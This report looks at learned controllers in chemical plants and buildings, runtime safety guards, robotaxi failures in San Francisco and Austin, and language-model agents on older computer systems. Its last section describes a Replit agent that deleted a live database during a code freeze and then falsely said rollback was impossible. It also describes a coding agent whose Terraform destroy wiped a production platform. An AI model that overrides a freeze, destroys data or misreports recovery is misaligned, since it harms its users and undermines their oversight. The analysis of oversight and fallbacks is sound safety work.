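The trials in commercial buildings used a better comparison. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learned controller and the old program, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. They also left out the two hours after each handover, about 8% of the data, so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's result.

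Engineers had tuned the old program before the trials, so the savings of 9% and 13% may understate the gain over an average plant's program. But savings over a full year could be smaller, because the trials took place between the hot and cold seasons. The controller saved less in hot weather with heavy loads, when the machines were near capacity and it had fewer choices.

Much of the work went into the old equipment and its data. Some sensors were stuck on one value, others jumped or gave physically impossible readings, and some reported in different units from the limits engineers had written for them. The software could fill short gaps in the data with earlier readings. That kept the controller running, but it meant the controller was acting on late readings, like the one that destabilised the cooling plant in the worked example.

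Before installing a new model, the engineers ran a few dozen kinds of checks on it, such as changing the number of chillers in the input to see whether the predicted energy use changed as expected. Early models failed these checks. The team also used hand-written rules to choose how many chillers to run, because that choice had to stay fixed for two hours and the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The trials are therefore evidence for a mixture of learned and hand-written control, supervised by people who knew the plant well.

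### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The cooling controllers mostly set targets for other controllers, but the Japanese automation company Yokogawa let a learned controller move valves directly. The test ran at a JSR chemical plant for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022 (Yokogawa, 2022). The controller used a reinforcement learning method called FKDPP to operate two valves on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. It had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

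Conventional automation had not managed this, so operators had adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Engineers trained the controller in a simulator and checked it against plant data. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The controller then took over, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms stayed active, as did its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold.

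No operator took over during the 35 days, and all the product met its specification, but the lack of takeovers is only partly reassuring. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several calls from operators asking if they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They could have stopped it themselves but phoned first, and the controller stayed on. That turned out well, but in a faster emergency the call could take up the time needed to stop the controller.

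ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the JSR business, formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control to maintain the liquid level. At a Yokogawa conference in 2026, an ENEOS manager said that the controller had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. Control Global produced its account of his talk with Yokogawa's support.

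Yokogawa's accounts seem to conflict on whether the control model was revised after a maintenance shutdown. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa listed as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after equipment modifications during a shutdown. In the later case study, it said that a new, more stable version started work in April 2022, after such a shutdown. Both could be true if the old version would also have worked, or if the accounts refer to different shutdowns. An unrevised model that kept working on altered equipment would be better evidence of resistance to distribution shift than one that engineers had revised.

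Plant staff at Yokkaichi said they could simply stop the AI and go back to normal operation, but for these two valves normal operation meant skilled adjustment by hand. After four years of automatic control, operators will have had much less practice at this. The company's production manager called the retirement of experienced staff a serious challenge for the industry.

### Newer deployments and the missing record

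The largest recent example is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated FKDPP controllers were running the unit that removes acid gases there. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* gives preliminary savings of 10–15% in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5% in power. The engineers again started with a simulator, then added control section by section, which gave them a chance to see whether the controllers disturbed one another. They kept the existing interlocks. The system was still being evaluated in detail when the companies announced it, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*.

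At other plants, models still only advise operators, as Google's did in 2016. The German company Evonik uses models at Marl and Antwerp to recommend settings, which operators review before acting. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use in one process fell by an average of 6% after the company introduced an operator dashboard in late 2024. Evonik is now developing a way to send the results to the control system automatically. At a TotalEnergies refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, a Honeywell system forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before the alarms, according to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*. Honeywell has also announced a product for autonomous control-room operations at Borouge International, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver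 autonomous control room operations* (2026), but the announcement is not evidence of how the product performs in a working plant.

None of these accounts describes an accident caused by a learned controller. That is encouraging, though it rules out less than it might seem to. If problems arise at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in four years is

e^(−4λ)

which is still 5% when λ is 0.75. Four clean years on one column are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about three problems every four years. More plants would narrow the range, but only if companies also reported the trials they abandoned. Counts of operator takeovers and automatic fallbacks would be more useful still, because they happen far more often than accidents.

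### A guard for an old valve

These plants all kept older controls or safety systems that could overrule the learned controller. A runtime guard formalizes this arrangement. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the plant and a simpler, trusted one stands by. A switching rule hands control to the trusted controller while that controller can still bring the plant back to safety. Switching only after the plant has crossed a safety limit may be too late. The guard has to calculate how far the plant's state could change before the trusted controller takes effect, but it doesn't have to assess whether the learned controller's choice is a good one.

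Take a tank whose level must not go above 100. At worst it rises by 2 units a minute, and the old inlet valve takes 5 minutes to close. To be safe, assume that liquid flows in at the full rate until the valve is completely shut. The highest level at which the guard can act is then

100 − 2 × (closing time + confirmation time)

If the guard acts by itself, it must do so by the time the level reaches 90. If an operator has three minutes to confirm the decision first, it must act by 84. A real guard would also need a margin for sensor error. If it read the level only every five minutes, as the cooling controllers read their sensors, the level could rise another 10 units before the guard detected the rise, so all the figures would have to be 10 lower.

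Now suppose that the valve has become stiff and takes 9 minutes to close, but nobody has told the guard.

| Valve closes in | Operator confirmation | Guard must act by | Highest level if the guard still assumes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | None | 90 | 100 |
| 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 84 | 100 |
| 9 minutes | None | 82 | 108 |
| 9 minutes | 3 minutes | 76 | 108 |

The automatic guard still acts at 90, but the level reaches 100 after 5 minutes, 4 minutes before the valve finishes closing. The guard with an operator overshoots 100 by the same amount. Even if the operator confirms at once and the valve starts closing when the level is at 84, the level reaches 102.

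This can happen without a failed part. Suppose the valve takes 9 minutes and its specification allows 10. The old controller kept the level near 60, so even with a valve that slow the level would have reached only 78, and nobody had a reason to time it. The learned controller runs the tank at 85 because that saves energy, and the guard permits it. The valve meets its specification, the controller stays within its limits, and the operator trusts a guard that has never failed. The tank overflows because the guard is set for a valve time of 5 minutes, which was measured when the valve was new.

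Engineers can reduce this danger by timing the valve whenever it moves and raising an alarm if it slows down. If it rarely moves, they can schedule tests that close it partway. They should then use the measured time to set the guard's trigger. A slower valve needs a lower trigger, which may interrupt normal operation. For example, a controller that keeps the level within 5% of 80 lets it reach 84, which would set off a trigger at 82. The plant must then either run at a lower level and give up some of the savings, or repair the valve.

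The operator's role can also change. With the valve working properly, the guard could sound an alert at 84 and close the valve automatically at 90 unless the operator has already acted. The operator would still have 3 minutes to respond, but the tank would no longer depend on a reply. An earlier forecast would also help. Warnings at Port Arthur came 12 minutes ahead on average, and the level in this tank would rise 24 units in that time. Some warnings will be shorter than average, so the guard still needs its own limit.

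### Changing controllers

A guard is only useful if the plant can survive the change of controller. Many conventional controllers set a valve using

u = K·e + I

where e is the present error, K is the gain and I is a running total built up from past errors. Suppose that the learned controller has a valve 70% open when the old controller takes over, and that K is 2 and e is 3. If the old controller still has I = 34 from the last time it ran, it asks for 2 × 3 + 34 = 40%, and the valve jumps 30 points. To prevent this, engineers make the idle controller follow the real valve position. At the handover it sets I to 70 − 6 = 64, starts from 70%, and moves gradually from there. This is called bumpless transfer, and smooth transfer was among the safeguards that Gamble and Gao listed for Google's system.

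A gradual start would be wrong in the tank emergency because it would use up minutes that the guard needs to close the valve. Routine and emergency handovers therefore need different rules.

Handing control back can also cause trouble. Suppose the guard returns the tank to the learned controller as soon as the level falls below 90, and the controller's target is still higher. The tank drains at 1 unit a minute with the valve shut, and the valve can reopen quickly. The guard acts at 90, but the level climbs to 100 while the valve closes. Ten minutes later the level is back at 90 and the learned controller starts to fill the tank again, so the level reaches its limit about every 15 minutes. If the guard hands back control at 70 instead, the cycle takes about 45 minutes, which reduces wear on the valve but doesn't remove the cause.

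In the building trials, Trane's staff had to flip a switch before the learned controller could resume. This stops the repeated switching between the controller and the fallback if staff find out why the fallback acted, but otherwise the switching continues at a slower rate.

Rapid switching between two controllers can destabilise a plant even when each controller is stable on its own. In a simplified example, controller A removes the temperature error at every step but leaves a flow error twice as large as the temperature error was. Controller B does the reverse, removing the flow error and leaving a temperature error twice as large. Starting from a temperature error of 1, controller A alone produces a flow error of 2, then removes it on the next step because there is no temperature error left to pass on. Controller B alone also removes all error within two steps. But if the plant switches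 controllers after every step, the error grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on, which a test of either controller alone would not show.

The usual remedy is to require a minimum time between switches, and in this example two steps are enough. An emergency switch to the trusted controller should not have to wait, so the delay should apply only to switching back from it.

A guard also affects what the controller learns. In the buildings, the management system could change an action before passing it to the equipment. If the records contain only the original request, the controller may learn from an action the equipment never carried out. The unreported override in the STPA example caused the same problem, and the same remedy works here.

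### The December 2025 guidance

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published voluntary advice for owners of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes. In a shorter summary, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) advises owners to add AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

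Many of the agencies' warnings match the difficulties in the cooling and tank examples. AI systems may be too slow for a plant's timing requirements, and cloud connections can add delay. Older equipment often lacks standard data formats and computing power. False alarms can distract operators and cause unnecessary shutdowns. Operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. The agencies also warn that tighter coupling between actions can make cascading failures more likely.

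They recommend a fallback to conventional automation or manual control for every process that uses AI, triggered when performance or safety falls below a set threshold. Staff should update their existing safety procedures with the new ways the system can fail and the steps for bypassing the AI. Owners should limit active control by AI without a person in the loop.

CISA and its partners give firmer advice on large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because they can give operators plausible but false information. A guard for the tank also needs to do the same thing every time the level reaches 90, but developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same input can produce different answers.

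### Can people provide the oversight?

The agencies expect human oversight to catch AI errors and keep operators in practice. They also acknowledge that problems with a system in active control can escalate before operators notice. Experiments on complacency and Bainbridge's work on lost skills suggest that human oversight is weak in many situations besides unusually fast emergencies.

Requiring a person to approve every action, instead of watching for bad ones, would mean 288 approvals a day for a controller that acts every five minutes. Google's operators had already found it too laborious to carry out their system's recommendations. Six months of review seemed useful at Yokkaichi, where operators had time to question unfamiliar behaviour and engineers could still change the controller. This supports human review before a controller takes over, but it is little evidence of whether someone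 would catch a rare error in the controller's fourth year.

The agencies also make a better-supported suggestion, which is to use safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to decide when a person should step in, so that nobody has to stay alert for hours while nothing happens. This only works if enough of the alarms are real. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs in one shift in 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of such faults but gives a false alarm in 2% of normal shifts. In 1,000 shifts it will give about one real alarm and 20 false ones, so fewer than 5% of its alarms are real. An operator with three minutes to confirm an alarm would have good reason to doubt it. The agencies advise owners to compare false positives with the base rate of real faults, which would reveal this problem before the detector went into use.

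Manual control is a weak fallback if nobody practises it. The agencies recommend training that maintains operators' skills alongside AI, including checking its output with their own senses or separate instruments. The building trials show one way to keep a fallback ready, although Luo and colleagues alternated controllers for a different reason. The old program ran every other day, so any fault in it had a good chance of showing up within two days. A plant that relies on operators as its fallback could schedule regular shifts of manual control, as Bainbridge suggested in 1983, though it would use more steam on those days.

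## Driverless taxis, remote staff and city infrastructure, 2023 to 2026

A chemical plant can switch from its learned controller back to the old one, but a driverless taxi has no driver to take over. When its software is unsure, it has to stop where it is, pull over, or ask remote staff for advice, and any of these can be the wrong choice. In 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco pulled over when it should have stayed still. Many Waymo cars in the same city should have kept moving during a 2025 incident but stopped instead.

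### Pulling over after a collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The engineering firm Exponent reviewed the crash for Cruise, which published the findings in January 2024. After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car in place or moved it out of traffic, depending on the type of collision it had detected. It misclassified this one as a side impact and tried to pull over. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. One of the car's cameras still showed the woman's legs, and the software briefly detected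 them, but it did not classify or track her.

The misreading was a fault in one component, so the failure was only partly emergent. But the fallback then worked as Cruise had designed it, and the car dragged an already injured woman along the road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to collisions.

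### What a remote assistant does

Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle, which still does the driving. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies in February 2026 how they used it. According to Waymo's reply, its assistants do not watch the cars. A car sends a question when it encounters an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed, and the question goes to an available assistant with the right certification. The assistant may check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. An answer takes seconds on average, and the car can reject it. In the vast majority of cases, the car resolves the situation before an assistant replies.

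This arrangement avoids the job that the safety driver had in Tempe, watching for hours while nothing happened. But the remote assistant joins a scene already under way and has only a few seconds to understand it, whereas Bainbridge's plant operators could come in early to get a sense of the process.

Driverless vehicles differ in what they do while they wait for remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, for whatever reason, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo told Markey that its cars keep driving themselves while they wait, and that they look for a place to pull over if they lose a stable connection. But Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that a car that has asked for confirmation at a traffic light without power waits until an assistant responds.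 By Waymo's account, then, a car that still had a good connection would stay at the junction if no assistant were free to answer.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any given time, as of 17 February 2026. They cover Waymo's whole fleet of about 3,000 cars in six cities, roughly one assistant for every 43 cars, although people often quote the figure in connection with San Francisco. Half work in the United States and half in the Philippines. Each may answer only certain types of question, so fewer than 70 would have been available for any one type. Waymo gave the figure two months after the blackout, and the number on duty that evening may have been different.

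### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of Pacific Gas and Electric's (PG&E's) customers in the city. Traffic lights began to go out around noon.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Sometimes a car sent an assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and they had worked well enough in smaller outages.

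The times below come from Waymo's filing and the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency submitted for itself and the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation fire, find a Waymo car blocking traffic, and have to move it |
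| About 15:00 | Waymo starts bringing some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level, and replies slow down |
| 17:14 | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 17:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a street on the way to another fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
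| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park its cars or bring them back |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of the kind the regulator asks about, in which a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the other 63, according to a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026), staff or emergency workers had to move the car. The summary's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once.

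The total is a poor measure of the harm. Waymo points out that it includes cars held up by ordinary traffic or other people's driving, and that nobody can always be certain a car needed the help it received. The total also counts a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one, and the city cannot tell short stops from long ones because Waymo treats the durations and locations as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that Waymo withheld even the total as a trade secret at a conference with the regulator in January. Waymo disclosed it three weeks later.

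San Francisco's records are also incomplete, because its staff were busy with the emergency. The records list 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a quarter involved several cars at once. Seven involved blocked buses or trams, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency workers moved stranded cars in at least four incidents, but Waymo knew of two.

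The city had trouble reaching the company as well. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the city's emergency number was receiving about 40% more calls than on an average day. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's management himself. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers had also spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to send a text message.

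Waymo later said the same surge in requests that had delayed answers to its cars had also slowed the hotline for people trying to clear the streets.

### A queue that feeds itself

An example with illustrative figures, not Waymo's, shows how quickly this can happen. If ten assistants each take 30 seconds to deal with a request, together they clear 20 a minute. If 15 requests arrive each minute, the staff keep up, with short waits when several arrive at once. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour it contains 300 requests, and a car that joins it will wait 15 minutes.

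The change in demand is modest. In a fleet of 3,000 cars, 15 requests a minute means each car sends one about every 200 minutes, and 25 a minute means one about every 120 minutes. On an ordinary day the requests are mostly unrelated, so they are spread out over time, but a power cut causes many cars to send the same request at once.

A waiting car also blocks the street, and cars stuck behind it may ask for a way round. Suppose that every 50 waiting cars cause one extra request a minute. If Q is the length of the queue and t is measured in minutes, then

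dQ/dt = 25 − 20 + Q/50

and, starting from an empty queue, Q = 250(e^(t/50) − 1).

| Minutes since the surge began | Queue without the loop | Wait (minutes) | Queue with the loop | Wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 75 | 3.8 | 87 | 4.4 |
| 30 | 150 | 7.5 | 206 | 10.3 |
| 45 | 225 | 11.3 | 365 | 18.2 |
| 60 | 300 | 15.0 | 580 | 29.0 |

The loop also makes recovery harder. Suppose the power returns after an hour and the original demand falls to 15 requests a minute. Without the loop, the queue empties in another hour. With it, the 580 waiting cars generate nearly 12 extra requests a minute, so the total is about 27 and the queue keeps growing. Restoring the power is enough to clear the streets eventually only if the queue is still below 250 cars, a level it reaches after 35 minutes. Beyond that, someone also has to add staff, take cars off the road or stop them from sending requests.

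The effort each remedy requires depends on when it starts. Three more assistants would stop the queue from growing at the start of the surge, but after an hour it would take nine. A real queue would level off at some point, since the fleet is finite and a car that is already waiting can't send another request. A good system can also discard requests that cars have resolved on their own, so that staff don't spend 30 seconds on each.

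A test of one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the San Francisco jam. The car would have stopped, asked a remote assistant for help, received a good answer within seconds and driven on. People had also followed the traffic rule for dark signals for decades. A power failure started the trouble, but the jam came from how the cars, the staff and the streets affected one another, which makes it a clearer emergent failure than the Cruise crash.

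### Managing the fleet or redesigning the stop

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, told Fortune that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo could not support so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

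His view has some support, since nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. But suspending a taxi service during a blackout also removes transport that people may need. Fortune spoke to a man who needed a car to the airport because his train station was out of action. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, told city supervisors that the company lets passengers finish their trips and so had not immediately cancelled those under way, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo could have refused new bookings earlier and still let those passengers finish their trips.

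In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith criticizes the stop itself. Waymo calls its system Level 4 under the driving automation standard of SAE International, an engineering body. A Level 4 system must manage failures and reach a safe state, called a minimal risk condition, without a person taking over. Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He thinks a car that pauses in an active lane "in a way that a human driver would not" while it waits for advice arguably belongs at Level 3.

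Waymo's best answer, that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, doesn't show that the cars could leave without human help. A car that stands at a junction for several minutes until somebody replies also drives away with no human at the wheel. For a fire engine behind it, a pause that long is little different from a breakdown.

Koopman's and Smith's diagnoses suggest different fixes. More staff and an earlier suspension would shorten the queue. A car that pulled to the kerb after about a minute without an answer would do less damage, however long the queue became. But pulling over has its own risks, as the Cruise crash showed, and a gridlocked street may have no free kerb. Smith also suspects that robotaxi companies manage their queues badly. Pictures from the blackout show some robotaxis blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first, and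 a system that treats each request separately would get that order right only by chance.

Waymo mostly changed how often its cars request remote help. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights, according to its product director, Chinmay Jain, quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Waymo also told the supervisors that it had given hotline staff more training and begun to rank problems by urgency. It apologised for the disruption but declined to say when it would have more capacity.

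Removing the confirmation request should prevent the same queue from forming again. It would help less in an earthquake or a flood, when cars would send remote staff several kinds of question at once and the phone networks might also fail. The old check presumably caught some mistakes, or at least Waymo once expected it to. Police officers often direct traffic by hand when the lights are out, so a car that crosses more decisively must also recognise an officer telling it to wait.

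San Francisco wants broader preparation, with the state requiring companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow, share data on where and how long their cars stop, and rehearse emergencies with city staff. The city reported that companies had cooperated best while waiting for a permit. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had earlier called for plans that covered overwhelmed remote assistants and blocked roads, so an event like the blackout could have been imagined beforehand. Waymo told the regulator that it saw no safety issue from the blackout for the rulemaking to address.

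### A wrong answer in Austin

Too few assistants were free in San Francisco. In Austin, Texas, one was available and gave the wrong answer.

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia drove around a stopped bus. NHTSA (2025) thought earlier incidents were very likely, given the fleet's mileage. Austin's school district, whose buses have cameras that record passing vehicles, had soon documented 19 incidents. It asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had complied and whether it planned a recall.

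Waymo updated its software on 17 November and filed a recall on 10 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect that, in certain circumstances, made a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its arm. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company said the new software did better than human drivers and refused to suspend service around schools. By then the school district had reported five more incidents in November.

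NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was travelling towards a school bus that had stopped to pick up pupils, with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and three human drivers then passed the bus. The car sent its remote assistants a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another driver went past, and then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the arms were still out, and the driver behind it followed, but there was no crash.

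The December recall dealt with software that set off too early. In this case the car stopped correctly, then set off after a remote assistant gave it false information, so an update that only made the software wait longer might not have helped. The NTSB has not yet explained the assistant's mistake.

Every company that replied to Markey claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this. The claim is easier to believe when the car's own sensors can reveal the danger, such as a cyclist in the path an assistant suggests. But when a car requests help determining whether a bus has active signals, its sensor data is presumably unclear, which leaves little to check the answer against.

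Markey's office wondered whether a slow connection had given the assistant an outdated picture. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Waymo reports a median delay of about 0.15 seconds each way for its American centres, and at least one car passed the bus between the question and the answer. The office also criticised Waymo for using assistants abroad who hold no US driving licence, but the assistant in this case was in Michigan.

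Asking a second assistant might help. If each assistant gets one such question in 200 wrong, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 40,000 times. The real gain would be smaller, because two people looking at the same unclear image may well make the same mistake. Checking every answer twice would also double the staff time, cutting capacity in the queue example from 20 requests a minute to ten. It would make more sense to reserve the second check for answers that could put a child in danger, since a wrong "Yes" only makes the car wait briefly.

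### Where the proceedings stand

The NTSB has since added other incidents in Austin to its investigation, including one on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). The agency's findings were still preliminary in September 2026. It can recommend changes but cannot order them.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review, covering 2,895 cars, of whether the 2025 update had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said every affected car had the new software. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. These statements can both be true, because the incidents could have happened before March. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the update was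 adequate, and it can press for another recall.

In mid-November, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several of the company's cars drove into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. An earlier 2026 recall had already covered closed construction zones, and NHTSA recorded at the time that Waymo had restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy.

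Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where people direct traffic by hand. The second followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and then had its view of the officer blocked, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had completed the software update for the second recall by 6 November but was still working on the freeway remedy. The recalls affected 4,488 cars, the entire fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The fleet had about 3,000 cars in February.

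The state's rules on emergency planning and stoppage data were still under discussion when San Francisco filed its comments in February. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who led the hearing on the blackout, said that a new state law would require companies to respond to emergency services within 30 seconds.

### What crash rates leave out

Waymo told Markey that in its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. It reports an 88% reduction for San Francisco. A reduction of that size would matter a great deal if it held nationwide, since about 40,000 people die on US roads each year. It is a separate statistical question how well that mileage can establish the rate of the rarest crashes.

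A crash rate does not include delays to ambulances, even if the patient gets worse. It also leaves out cars that pass a stopped school bus, unless they hit someone. Because the rate averages over good and bad days, and Waymo's cars cover more than four million miles a week, one chaotic evening in one city would hardly change it. The company also keeps updating its software, so some of the miles in the rate were driven by versions no longer in use.

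For school buses, the useful measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers, while Waymo claims that its updated cars are better. Measuring this rate would do much to settle the question, but it would require cameras on the buses, because a city that relies on bystanders will miss most violations by both people and robotaxis.

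Austin's school district wanted Waymo's cars off the roads only while children were getting on and off buses, so the company could have operated for the rest of the day. One reader of Koopman's article asked whether a few rare failures might be acceptable in exchange for far fewer deaths. The crash figures would matter a great deal if society had to choose between preventing those failures and reducing deaths, but the district's request did not require that choice.

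## Language-model agents running older computer systems, 2025 and 2026

Waymo designs its driving system, trains the staff who advise it and decides where the cars operate. Companies that let language-model agents run their computers usually have less control over the whole system. One supplier provides the model, another may provide the program that carries out its commands, and the databases and servers may be years older than either.

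*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language-model agent works. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a request to another program. Software called the harness carries out the proposal and returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next step. An agent repairing a slow website might read the logs, restart a server and read the logs again, repeating these steps until the logs look normal. The agent is therefore a learned controller in a feedback loop, like the one in the cooling trials. That controller could only choose settings within fixed limits, whereas an agent can often enter any command that a member of staff could.

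Older computer systems are poorly suited to language-model agents. Administrators gave trusted staff permission to do far more than any one task required, and staff seldom used the extra access. Many commands take effect immediately and can't be undone. Often only the people who built a system know which parts depend on which. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), David Loker of CodeRabbit, a company that sells code reviews, says that large companies have a lot of legacy code with little documentation, so AI tools struggle to find the context they need.

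Approval steps also depend on somebody having time to think about each command. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well be harmless, but a person who nearly always clicks yes is likely to read them less carefully.

### Three deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, during which nobody should change anything, but the agent deleted the application's live database. It then wrote that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. Lemkin later posted that the rollback had worked, according to LatestLY, although Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, states that a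 rollback also covers database changes.

Lemkin had forbidden changes, but apparently only by instructing the agent not to make them. The platform let an agent doing development work reach live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. It also added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's platform was not old, so the case is better evidence of problems with permissions than of problems with ageing equipment.

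Older records played a larger part in the deletion of a production database in February 2026. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the DataTalks.Club course platform, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, a hand-written program that creates and deletes cloud equipment. Terraform lists the equipment it manages in a state file. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform treated his existing equipment as missing and began to create duplicates.

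Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it. He did not notice that the agent had unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. The agent then proposed Terraform's "destroy" command as a cleaner way to finish. That seemed reasonable to Grigorev, and he let the agent run it. The command deleted the platform, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, found a copy he could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

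Terraform deleted the resources listed in its state file, so the same command would have removed the duplicates if it had used the newer file. The command's effect had changed with the file, much as Knight Capital's flag had acquired a new meaning in 2012. Earlier, the agent had sensibly recommended keeping the two projects separate, but Grigorev had refused in order to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

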